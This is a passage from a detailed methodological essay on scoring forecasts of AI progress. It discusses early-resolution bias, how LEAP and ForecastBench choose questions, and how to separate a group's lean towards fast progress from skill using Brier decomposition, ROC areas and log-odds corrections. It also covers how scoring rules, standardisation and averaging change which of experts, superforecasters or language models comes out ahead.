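The fast group scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 on each of the three early successes, and the slow group scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. By 2030 there have also been a fourth success and six failures. The fast group scores 0.36 on each failure, and the slow group scores 0.09. The fast group's final average is (4 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.36)/10 = 0.28, and the slow group's is (4 × 0.49 + 6 × 0.09)/10 = 0.25. The fast group was ahead in 2025 but is behind in 2030, though neither group has changed its forecasts.

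Treating the pending questions as failures in 2025 happens to give the right winner here, but it exaggerates the slow group's lead, because a milestone due in 2030 hasn't failed in 2025.

If one group always says *a* and the other always says *b*, with *a* the higher, the earlier formula for the gap between two Brier scores averages out to

(*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b* − 2*f*)

where *f* is the share of milestones that AI reaches. The group with the higher forecast wins when *f* is above the midpoint of the two forecasts, here 45%. AI reached 40% of the milestones by 2030, so the slow group won narrowly. But among the questions that resolved early, *f* is 100% by construction, and the higher forecast wins whatever happens later.

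Scoring only the milestones that AI has already reached also undermines the incentive to be honest. The Brier score rewards honesty if every question eventually counts, but if a prize depends only on reached milestones, the best strategy is to say 100% every time.

Questions asking for a date have the same fault. Suppose forecasters correctly believe that each of many milestones is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2023 to 2032, so their median forecast for each is the end of 2027. Researchers who look at the end of 2025 will find that every milestone reached so far came at least two years before that median. They may wrongly conclude that the forecasters were too cautious, because they are counting only the milestones that arrived early.

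Two Metaculus questions show how long the wait can be. The user qumeric (2022), in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal*, asked when AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. The question could have stayed open until the end of 2079, but it resolved in February 2025. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) asks when an open-source system will win gold at the equivalent mathematics contest. It was still open in October 2025, with a closing date in 2100. A forecaster who had said that neither would happen this century would already have a very poor score on the programming question but, even if right about the mathematics question, would get no credit for it until 2100.

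Early resolution favours people who expect the event. Most AI milestones that forecasters get asked about are advances, so it usually favours people who expect fast progress. But a question on whether a government will ban large AI training runs by 2030 would resolve early only if there were a ban, and would favour people who expected one.

XPT's question about the year AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad resolved because AI won gold. The Forecasting Research Institute reports this result with three benchmark outcomes in its summary of participants' performance on AI, but does not say there whether the question counted in the groups' overall accuracy scores. Another XPT question, on the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, remains open until 2030. The Olympiad question would presumably still be open too if AI had not won gold.

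The experts gained far more from AI's success than the superforecasters would have gained from a failure. It would take about 17 similar questions without a success to offset this one, and a score based on resolved milestones would leave out all 17.

This probably had little effect on XPT's overall near-tie, because a gap of 0.12 on one of 38 questions changes the average by only 0.003. The experts' lead on AI doesn't depend on it either. Experts gave the other three outcomes an average probability of 30%, and superforecasters gave them 12%. Those three questions concerned benchmark scores and would have resolved whether the scores were high or low. The risk is larger in future studies that ask about dozens of milestones and publish results every year.

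### How LEAP and ForecastBench make their questions

LEAP's organisers collect ideas for questions from academic papers, policy reports, forecasting sites, public writings by leading figures in AI, FRI's own earlier research and respondents' suggestions. An academic advisory board also contributes. FRI then turns the ideas into questions with resolution rules. The LEAP paper's authors include eleven academics, among them Tetlock and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

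The questions fall into five categories: what goes into AI (such as investment and electricity), what AI can do, how widely people use it, its effects on society, and broad scenarios for its future. FRI plans to repeat some questions every year and adds others when a new model, benchmark or policy debate attracts attention.

LEAP has mostly avoided benchmark questions. Of the 15 forecasting questions that FRI kept from LEAP's first three waves, only three depend on AI's performance on benchmarks or unsolved mathematics problems. One is about FrontierMath, one compares open and closed models on several benchmarks, and one is about the Millennium Prize Problems. The other 12 cover subjects such as drug sales, employment and AI companions.

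A balanced list of questions can still give an unbalanced early score if some questions resolve sooner than others. LEAP's first forecast on the FrontierMath benchmark was for 1 January 2026, whereas its first forecasts on driverless rides and electricity use are for 2027. Researchers who scored LEAP in early 2026 would therefore give benchmarks more weight than the full list does.

ForecastBench relies much more on software. Every night, its system gathers questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting sites, and the other five are datasets on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and the American economy. The system turns the data into questions by filling in templates. One example is whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% from this month's number. The system also uses a language model to identify and discard poor questions. The question bank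 that Karger and colleagues described in their ForecastBench paper held 6,435 questions, not counting pairs.

Every two weeks the system draws 1,000 questions for AI models, half of them combinations of two simpler questions. People get 200 of the simpler ones. Each question based on data asks for forecasts at eight fixed intervals, from a week to ten years, so it can't resolve early because of a dramatic event.

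Drawing questions at random removes a lot of human choice, but not all of it. People on the forecasting sites still decide what to ask, and ForecastBench gives priority to their actively traded questions. It also takes equal numbers of questions from each source. The conflict database supplied 3,220 questions to the bank and an American economic database supplied 166, so a typical economic question was about 19 times as likely to be drawn as a typical conflict question. Taking equal numbers from each source and taking numbers in proportion to its size are both easy to defend, but they give different tests.

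ForecastBench scores unresolved questions from forecasting sites against the site's latest crowd forecast until the real outcome is known. In the ten-milestone example, suppose that in 2025 the crowd gives each of the seven pending milestones a 20% chance. The fast group's average score becomes 0.16 and the slow group's 0.154, practically a tie. This is much closer to the final result than the scores on the three successes alone.

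The weakness of this method is that the crowd's forecast determines which group wins. If the crowd had forecast 40% instead, the fast group would have led by 0.076 to 0.154. A crowd of generalists will probably share some of the superforecasters' assumptions, so the method suits a comparison of two AI models better than a comparison of experts with superforecasters.

Early scores can also shift as the mix of resolved questions changes. If the later questions on ForecastBench were of a different kind, that might partly explain the drop in AI models' rankings there, which Good Judgment attributes to noise.

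### What the remedies cost

Researchers could define a population of questions before anyone forecasts, and draw from it at random. They might list every benchmark on a public leaderboard on 1 January and ask whether the best score on each will rise by five points within a year. Neither group could then complain that someone had picked questions to favour the other. But the population would include only questions about things that somebody already measures regularly, such as benchmark scores and downloads. It would probably exclude whether AI will transform drug discovery, which a health ministry might care about far more.

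Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, see the choice of questions as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommend a mix of questions with different strengths. They describe a 2015 exercise in which experts nominated early signs that AI would disrupt office work by about 2040. The experts looked for signs that were closely linked to that outcome but only weakly linked to each other. Questions chosen this way should be more useful than random ones, but the people who choose them could again favour one group.

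One solution is to let both groups propose the same number of questions. Suppose each group leads by 0.05 on the questions it proposes. If experts propose 30 and superforecasters propose 10, the experts will lead by 0.025 overall, purely because they proposed more. If each group proposes 20, the leads cancel. LEAP has more than five times as many experts as superforecasters, so an open invitation to propose questions could easily produce this kind of imbalance.

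Two sides can jointly choose a concrete question on which their views of AI progress give different answers, as the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky did for a bet. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* puts Christiano's probability of a gold by 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. They still had trouble with the terms. Christiano later explained on Manifold that he had used an existing definition, under which the AI had to be built before the contest, and that Yudkowsky had never offered a more precise one.

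Equal nomination can also make a study less relevant, because each side has a reason to choose questions it expects to win. Experts might propose obscure benchmarks that they work on, and superforecasters might propose dramatic events that almost certainly won't happen. Giving each side a veto would prevent the worst choices, but it might also remove the questions on which they disagree most, which are the most useful for finding out who is right. It seems better to let a third party draw at random from both lists, after removing only questions that nobody could resolve.

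Researchers can also fix the weight of each topic in advance. Suppose experts lead by 0.06 on questions about AI's capabilities and superforecasters lead by 0.04 on questions about its social effects. With 45 capability questions and five on social effects, a simple average puts the experts ahead by 0.05. Weighting the two topics equally cuts the experts' lead to 0.01, and giving social effects three-quarters of the weight puts superforecasters ahead by 0.015. A labour ministry and a security agency might reasonably choose different weights and therefore disagree about which group forecasts better.

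Even an unweighted average gives more weight to questions with several dates or parts if each is counted separately. If a benchmark question has three dates and a question about jobs has one, the benchmark question gets three times the weight. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that XPT participants debated 59 questions, while FRI counts 172, presumably because it counts dates and parts separately.

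Fixed weights let a study keep the topics that matter to its users, but the result may depend on very few outcomes. In the example with equal weights, the five questions on social effects determine half the score. If the gaps between the groups vary equally on all 50 questions and are independent, the weighted average is only as precise as a simple average of 18 questions. Adding more benchmark questions would hardly improve precision, so the researchers would need more questions on social effects, which are the hardest to write.

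Early resolution is the easiest problem to fix. Researchers can ask for the probability of each milestone by several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2035, and score every 2027 forecast once 2027 is over, including those on milestones that AI missed. They would score the 2030 forecasts only once 2030 is over, even for milestones that AI has already reached. Many LEAP questions already use fixed dates. For XPT's date questions, FRI could use the probabilities that participants gave to each year to work out how likely they thought each milestone was by the end of 2025, and score every forecast on that basis.

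The forecasts that come due first are about the near future. A score for 2027 could show who understands next year's models, but governments may care more about the 2030s. Long-range forecasts can take decades to score. *Long range subjective probability* used questions that researchers had first asked in 1988 and 1997, and the last of them could not be scored until 2022.

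## Telling a lean towards fast progress from forecasting skill

When one group forecasts AI better than another, even a good mix of questions doesn't fully explain why. XPT's experts gave higher probabilities than its superforecasters to all four AI outcomes that FRI highlighted. The experts may have known more about where the technology was heading, or they may have expected more progress of every kind, in years when AI happened to progress quickly.

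Three of the outcomes were benchmark scores, on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probabilities in the first two columns below. The last column multiplies the superforecasters' odds by 3.4 on every outcome. (Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 20% means odds of 0.25.)

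| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters with odds × 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 26% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 21% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 46% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 7.4% |

The last column is always within five percentage points of the experts' forecast. A superforecaster who raised every forecast by the same factor, without knowing anything more about any benchmark, would have looked much like an expert.

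All four outcomes were advances that both groups had thought unlikely, so raising all the forecasts would have improved them. Someone who had put 90% on all four without reading about any of them would have scored better than both groups. The experts may still have known more, but these results don't show it.

### One ranking, two winners

Suppose a slow group gives four AI milestones chances of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A fast group takes those forecasts and adds 1.5 to the natural logarithm of the odds (the log odds), which multiplies the odds by about 4.5. Its forecasts are 33%, 53%, 66% and 75%.

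| Mean Brier score | Slow group | Fast group |
|---|---|---|
| If the last three milestones happen | 0.375 | 0.128 |
| If only the last one happens | 0.125 | 0.221 |

The fast group wins easily if AI progresses quickly and loses if it doesn't. In both cases, each group gave every milestone that happened a higher probability than every milestone that didn't, so the groups discriminate equally well and differ only in how high their probabilities are overall.

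The simplest way to measure that level is to compare a group's average forecast with the share of events that happened. The slow group averages 25% and the fast group 57%. If three of the four milestones happen, the slow group's average is 50 points too low and the fast group's is 18 points too low. If only one happens, the slow group's average is right and the fast group's is 32 points too high.

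Researchers have to decide in advance which answer to each question counts as more progress. Otherwise, a lean towards fast progress will raise forecasts on some questions and lower them on others, and the effects will cancel out. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) recoded geopolitical questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Murphy and colleagues likewise converted LEAP forecasts to a scale on which higher always means faster progress.

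It isn't always obvious which of two forecasts implies faster AI progress. In the fourth LEAP wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists forecast what share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have at most one year's experience. For 2040, the median superforecaster expected 10% and the median expert 7.8%. The experts' figure may be lower because they expect AI to do more of the junior work, but some panelists gave other reasons, such as outsourcing and the state of the economy.

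For numerical forecasts, researchers can check how often the outcome is above the group's median. If the group has no lean towards fast or slow progress, that should happen about half the time. On XPT's three benchmarks, both groups gave less than a 50% chance to the scores that AI achieved, so both were too low every time. Three related outcomes are far too few to show a consistent lean. If a group's medians were too low on 70% of questions in the long run, a study would need about 47 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting the lean.

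### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to divide the Brier score into parts in 1973. Put together all the questions to which a group gave the same probability, *pₖ*. Let *nₖ* be the number of those questions and *oₖ* the share of them on which the event happened. With *n* questions in total, and *ō* the share of events that happened overall, the Brier score equals

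(1/*n*) Σ *nₖ*(*pₖ* − *oₖ*)² − (1/*n*) Σ *nₖ*(*oₖ* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how well the group separates likely events from unlikely ones, and higher resolution improves the score. The last term depends only on the events, so it is the same for every group.

If there are 100 milestones at each of the four levels in the example, and 33, 53, 66 and 75 of them happen, respectively, both groups have a resolution of 0.025. The fast group's Brier score is 0.22 and the slow group's is 0.32. The whole difference comes from calibration error, which is zero for the fast group and 0.103 for the slow group.

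The method is useless with only the original four milestones. Each probability occurs once, so *oₖ* is always 0 or 1, resolution cancels the last term, and the entire Brier score counts as calibration error. Even ten questions at each probability level are too few, because a perfectly calibrated fast group would still have an apparent calibration error of about 0.02 by chance, as large as the differences researchers want to find. A hundred questions at each level would reduce that error to 0.002.

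Overconfidence can produce a poor calibration score even in a group with no lean towards fast progress. An overconfident group gives probabilities that are too high for likely events and too low for unlikely ones, so its average forecast can still be correct. Researchers therefore need to check the direction of the errors as well as their size.

### Measuring discrimination alone

Researchers can measure discrimination separately from the general level of the forecasts by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows how many real events a group would catch, and how many false alarms it would raise, as the probability that counts as a warning falls. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

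In both cases of the four-milestone example, each group has an area of 1. If only the first milestone happened, each would have an area of 0. The two groups' areas are always equal, because adding the same amount to every log odds leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged. Superforecasters were good at discrimination in the study by Mellers and colleagues that the Hindustan Times recounted.

XPT's four AI outcomes can't be used to calculate the area under the ROC curve, because all four events happened and the calculation also needs events that didn't. A study needs many of both. Suppose that two groups have areas near 0.80 and that the chance errors in those areas have a correlation of 0.8. By a standard approximation, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 120 events that happened and 120 that didn't. If only one event in five happens, it takes about 100 that happened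 and 390 that didn't.

A good area alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A group that says 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% has the same area as one that says 33%, 53%, 66% and 75%. A forecast of 4% would badly mislead a ministry planning for an event with a true chance of 75%, however well the group had ranked that event.

### Removing the lean before scoring

Researchers can also correct each group's overall tendency to forecast too high or too low, and then compare Brier scores. For each group, they add the same number to the log odds of all its forecasts, chosen so that the resulting probabilities add up to the number of events that happened.

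If the last three milestones happen, the slow group needs an increase of 2.4 and the fast group needs an increase of 0.9. Both then have forecasts of 55%, 74%, 83% and 88%, and the same Brier score, 0.105. If only the last milestone happens, the slow group needs no correction and the fast group needs a reduction of 1.5. Both then score 0.125. If either group had known something about particular milestones that the other didn't, their corrected scores would have differed. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) similarly suggests removing any bias from forecasts before combining them.

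Researchers should estimate the correction on one set of questions and apply it to another, because a correction fitted to the scored outcomes makes both groups look better than they are. With 100 independent questions, 20 of which end in a success, the standard error of a group's correction is about 0.25 in log odds, or a little more. That is enough to detect a lean as large as the gap between XPT's groups, which averaged 1.2 across the four AI outcomes. But comparing the corrected scores still requires hundreds of questions if the remaining difference is small.

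The method fails if every event in the sample happened, as with XPT's four AI outcomes. The best correction would then be infinite, because it would raise every forecast to 100%.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues split forecasting error differently, into bias, partial information and noise. Their example is predicting whether a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses, which has a 25% chance. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. One who sees the first toss has partial information, and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

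The model assumes that each real event has a hidden, normally distributed quantity, and that the event happens if this quantity is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect impression of the quantity. Bias is the average difference between the impression and the true quantity, information is the covariance between the two, and noise is the variance in the impression that is unrelated to the true quantity. Satopää and colleagues use this hidden scale because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. If a group's average forecast is near 100%, its forecasts can't vary much, so on the probability scale a large bias would make the group's noise look small.

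They fitted the model to forecasts from the geopolitical tournament that produced the superforecasters, made 30 days before each question resolved. One comparison used 140 questions, about a fifth of which ended in change:

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (above zero means expecting too much change) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (1 would be perfect) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
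| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

A bias of 0.36 would raise an untrained individual's forecast from 20% to about 34%. The superforecasters' bias would lower a 20% forecast to 16%, though the data are also consistent with no bias. The effect of changing noise, bias or information depends on the other two, so the researchers averaged the results over all six orders of changing them. In the model, lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, smaller bias for about a third and better information for about a sixth.

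Part of the superforecasters' advantage in geopolitics came from not expecting too much change on questions where change was rare. AI benchmark scores rose a great deal between 2022 and 2025, so the same restraint may have hurt them there. Their success with low forecasts in geopolitics doesn't show that their low forecasts on AI reflected skill.

The restraint could also go too far in geopolitics. About ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, because their average forecast had fallen below the rate at which change occurred. Satopää and colleagues suspect some were trying to rank first by forecasting 0% while a surprise was still possible.

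The model needs a lot of data. Its comparisons used 87 to 191 questions, and if a fifth of the questions in a sample of 140 end in change, the sample contains only about 28 changes. In simulations with 100 questions, the typical error in each estimate was below 0.14, and usually well below 0.05. The questions also have to be fairly independent. In the tournament, forecasts on different questions had an average correlation of only 0.12, but the researchers warn that economic indicators may all reflect a single process. AI benchmarks seem likely to have the same problem.

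The parts also describe the fitted model, and the improvement it implies can differ from the improvement in the actual scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the method to compare versions of a language model and found that the modelled and observed improvements differed by roughly one to two percent of the original language model's Brier score.

A shared lean matters more when forecasts are combined. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Errors in opposite directions cancel, but a shared lean stays in the average. A general difference in optimism may therefore account for more of the result when researchers compare the combined forecasts of experts and superforecasters than when they compare two individuals.

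### Climate technology as a check

The XPT's climate questions covered a field where progress was slower than expected. Experts predicted cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture for 2024 than superforecasters did, and were further off on both.

Experts expected more progress than superforecasters on all six outcomes, four in AI and two in climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' when progress was fast and less accurate when it was slow. This pattern would result if specialists generally overestimate progress in their own field.

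The climate forecasts came from different experts than the AI forecasts, so an error by hydrogen specialists can't show that AI researchers had no good reason for their optimism. Two outcomes are also very little evidence. The climate results do rule out the simpler explanation that superforecasters always expect too little change, because they overestimated progress in climate technology too, though by less than the experts did.

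Behavioural scientists have shown a similar lean in their own field. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that they overestimate the effects of nudges, which are small changes in how people are offered a choice. Experience reduced this bias, but the bias that remained among the most experienced scientists was larger than the gap between them and novices. The paper suggests that selective exposure to evidence and motivated reasoning may sustain the bias. AI researchers could be subject to both, although their forecasts on XPT's benchmarks were too low.

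### What LEAP adds

Even before many questions have resolved, LEAP lets researchers compare how fast different groups expect AI to progress. Across forecasts with a clear link to AI's capabilities and effects, Murphy and colleagues found that experts predicted faster progress than members of the public 16% more often than chance. They also compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly, and found that neither group systematically expected more AI progress. In that sample, at least, general forecasting skill and expectations about AI seem unrelated.

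An early result from LEAP's fourth wave shows that a group can expect more progress than others and still expect too little. In late 2025, experts forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast.

The score came from the problem set for the third quarter of 2025, and the set changes over time. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that models may do worse on later sets, but the question will still resolve at 33% or higher. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, while the experts' forecast amounted to about two. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different problems. The experts did forecast too low,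 but the result is weaker evidence of a sudden jump in ability than it appears from the percentages.

It also can't show which group forecast better without the superforecasters' forecasts for the same date. If the superforecasters' median was below 14%, the experts were closer, but for the same reason as in XPT. The result would then do little to distinguish knowledge of programming benchmarks from a general tendency to expect faster progress.

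Questions on which the groups' usual order reverses are more useful. On when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more, the public's median date was 2031, compared with 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. In the fifth wave, superforecasters expected the fastest progress. Their median date for AI beating the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

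The superforecasters' date looks like the best of the three so far, because FRI found in July 2026 that AI had probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark, as Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) notes. Matching them is different from beating them, however, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company says it hasn't found language models to equal superforecasters in its own client work, though that is a small sample.

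Superforecasters are the specialists when the subject is forecasting, so the reversal has two possible explanations. They may have understood better than AI researchers how far machines had come at forecasting, or they may have leaned towards expecting progress in their own field, as the climate experts did. Either way, superforecasters don't expect slow progress from AI on every question.

### When a general expectation is knowledge

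A defender of the AI experts could reply that the most important thing to know about AI in 2022 was that progress would be fast. If the experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and were right, they deserve credit for it. Removing their lean before scoring would discard the part of their forecasts that a government most needed.

That is a good reply if the government wants forecasts about the same field under similar conditions. The government can then use the raw Brier score, which reflects the general level of the forecasts, and needn't care whether the experts could tell one benchmark from another. A corrected score would be the wrong guide, because nobody will know the right correction for next year's forecasts when the government has to use them.

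The reply is weaker as a claim about skill, because a single period of rapid progress can't show that a group knows how fast AI moves in general. Suppose a fast group gives each of four milestones a 60% chance, a slow group gives each 30%, and all four happen. If the milestones are independent, the result is 16 times as likely under the fast group's forecasts, because 0.6/0.3 is 2 and 2⁴ is 16. If one breakthrough decides all four, the result is only twice as likely. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then give the fast group about a 67% chance, instead of 94%.

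Better evidence of skill would come from a group that changes its expectations when conditions change. Suppose one group gives two AI milestones 60% each and two climate milestones 20% each, while another gives all four 40%. If both AI milestones happen and neither climate milestone does, the first group has an area under the ROC curve of 1 and the second has 0.5. The first group's advantage would look like a lean towards fast progress on the AI questions alone, but it counts as discrimination on the mixed set because the group correctly expected AI to move faster than climate.

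Comparing different years can provide the same kind of contrast within AI. If experts raise their forecasts before fast years and lower them before slow ones, their general expectation contains information. If they are equally optimistic every year, they will win in fast years and lose in slow ones. Researchers could test this by scoring several yearly rounds of forecasts, fixing the direction of each question in advance and not correcting for the general level of the forecasts. They would need at least one round in which AI progressed more slowly than the experts had expected.

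## How scoring rules and averaging change the winner

Even with a fair sample of questions from fast and slow years, researchers still have to choose how to score the forecasts and how to combine them, and either choice can decide who wins. Suppose that ten AI events could happen by a deadline and only one does. One group gave every event a 0.1% chance and the other gave every event a 20% chance:

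| | Group that said 0.1% | Group that said 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.0998 | 0.1000 |
| Mean log score | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The low group does slightly better on the Brier score, but the high group does much better on the log score. Both rules are proper, so neither group could have expected to improve its score by misstating its beliefs.

The best single forecast to repeat for all ten events would have been 10%. The Brier score depends on the distance from 10%, which is 9.9 percentage points for the group that said 0.1% and 10 for the group that said 20%. The log score depends more on the ratio to 10%, and 0.1% is one hundredth of 10% while 20% is only twice it.

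### Matching the rule to the decision

The disagreement is easier to understand if someone acts on the forecasts, such as a government that takes precautions whenever a forecast is above some threshold *t*. If a false alarm causes a loss of *t* and a missed event causes a loss of 1 − *t*, precautions are worthwhile exactly when the true chance is above *t*.

With a threshold of 5%, the 20% group's forecasts trigger precautions against all ten events, and the nine false alarms carry a total penalty of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The 0.1% group's forecasts trigger none, and the missed event carries a penalty of 0.95. With a threshold of 15%, the penalties are 1.35 for the false alarms and 0.85 for the miss. The 20% group is the better guide for thresholds between 0.1% and 10%, and the 0.1% group is better between 10% and 20%. Below 0.1% or above 20%, both groups' forecasts lead to the same decisions.

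A proper score adds up these losses over all thresholds (Merkle and Steyvers, 2013, *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*). Proper rules differ only in the weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which is why the two groups nearly tie. The log score weights a threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

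Decisions about rare AI events often depend on low probability thresholds. A government might prepare for an AI-enabled attack on the power grid if the chance is at least 2%. If the true chance is 5% and a group forecasts 0.1%, a government relying on that forecast would not prepare. Yet the error adds only 0.0024 to the group's expected Brier score. Forecasting 54.9% when the true chance is 50% adds the same amount and would rarely change a decision. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the rare-event error is about 30 times as large as for the error near 50%.

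One rare event can dominate a log score, however. In a study with 38 questions, a forecaster who gives 0.1% to an event that happens adds 0.18 to their mean log score, about a quarter of what they would score by always saying 50%. One question can add at most 0.026 to the mean Brier score, about a tenth of the Brier score for always saying 50%. A log-score comparison may therefore need more questions, especially if a few forecasts are close to zero.

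Many people round very low probabilities to 0%. Rounding 0.4% to 0% barely changes a forecaster's Brier score, but it makes the log score infinite if the event happens. Researchers can replace 0% with a small number, but the penalty then depends on which number they choose. If the event happens, it is 6.9 with 0.1% and 9.2 with 0.01%. It would be fairer to tell participants about the log score before they answer and let them enter decimals. Groups may also differ in their habits. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the log score, so regulars on Metaculus have had more reason to avoid 0%.

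It is less clear how often the choice of rule changes a ranking in practice. Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people who had forecast the same 21 world events, once by Brier score and once by log score. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One person came third on the Brier score and last on the log score because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. But ten people is a tiny sample, and an earlier comparison, Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007), found high correlations between rankings under the popular rules, though some individuals still moved many places.

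Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 people with the crowd's simple average. The average beat 519 of them on the Brier score and a similar share on the log score. Under another proper rule, which puts more weight on low thresholds, it beat only 333. The average was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that happened. Individuals predicted change more often and so avoided the heaviest penalties. A study that compares a panel's average with single forecasters could therefore reach opposite conclusions under two proper rules.

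They advise first deciding how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss, then choosing a scoring rule to match. In their data, once they had fixed that ratio, the exact rule made little difference as long as the false alarm accounted for between about 0.2 and 0.8 of the two errors' combined harm. Catastrophic AI risks fall well outside that range, since a government might accept 50 false alarms to avoid one miss, which would put the false alarm's share at about 0.02. For those questions, researchers should publish results under several rules.

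The same lead can look large or small depending on the units used to report the score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduces the Brier Index, which is 100% × (1 − √Brier score). At the time, superforecasters scored 70.6% on ForecastBench and the best language models scored 67.9%. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.086 and 0.103. The gap is 2.7 points on the index, but the models' Brier score is about 19% higher (worse) than the superforecasters'.

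The index keeps the order of the groups only if researchers take the square root after averaging. If they take the square root for each question first, they get the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and averaging those differences rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance of happening would then expect to score best by forecasting 0%.

### Scoring ranges and putting questions on one scale

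Forecasts of quantities raise the same problem. Suppose two groups give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for a benchmark score, and the outcome is 80. The table gives the average of the three percentile penalties described earlier, and the log score if each group's percentiles come from a normal distribution (lower is better for both):

| | Percentiles | Average percentile penalty | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
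| Group A | 70, 72, 74 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Group B | 50, 65, 80 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Group A wins on the percentile penalty because its numbers are closer to 80 overall. But it was far too confident and gave almost no probability density to a score near 80, so it does poorly on the log score, which uses the density each group gave to the actual outcome.

Three percentiles don't specify a whole distribution, so the log score here depends on the shape we assume. With fatter tails (a Laplace distribution), groups A and B nearly tie at about 4.5. So if a study collects only three percentiles, the percentile penalty is the safer main score.

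Researchers who have a full distribution can use the continuous ranked probability score, which Real World Data Science (2023) lists alongside the log score as a proper rule for this purpose. They calculate the Brier score for the forecast that the outcome will be no higher than a given value, then add up these scores across all possible values. Averaging the percentile penalty over all percentiles and doubling it gives the same result. This score penalizes extreme misses less than the log score does.

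The tails matter for AI because outcomes have landed there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where the true score was in the far right tail of their distributions. With only quartiles, a researcher couldn't tell a group that had allowed a 5% chance of such a score from one that had practically ruled it out. More percentiles would help. In the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues describe in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, forecasters give five increasing values for each question.

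Errors measured in dollars, tonnes and benchmark points are hard to add up. Tournament organisers usually adjust scores for the difficulty of each question, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023). A common method subtracts the average score on a question from each person's score, then divides by the standard deviation of everyone's scores. This puts all questions in the same units, but it also changes how much each question counts.

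Suppose scores on one question have a standard deviation of 0.2, and experts lead by 0.10. On a second question, almost everyone agrees, so the standard deviation is only 0.01, and superforecasters lead by 0.01. In raw scores, experts lead by an average of 0.045. In standardised scores, experts lead by half a standard deviation on the first question and trail by a whole one on the second, so superforecasters lead by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. Standardising changes the winner because it gives a trivial difference of opinion on the second question more weight than the larger difference on the first.

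Outliers cause the opposite problem. If one participant types 1,000 instead of 10, the standard deviation becomes very large and the question hardly counts. A scale set in advance avoids both problems. For a benchmark, researchers could divide errors by the typical yearly change in its top score over the past few years. They could keep yes/no questions in Brier points and report those results separately.

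### Why a larger group gets a better average

Combining forecasts favours whichever group has more people, even if the people are no better. Let member *i*'s forecast miss the true probability by

*b* + *uᵢ*

where *b* is a bias that the whole group shares and *uᵢ* is that member's own deviation. The deviations average zero, have variance σ², and are independent. When researchers average *n* forecasts, the shared bias stays and the deviations partly cancel, so the average misses by

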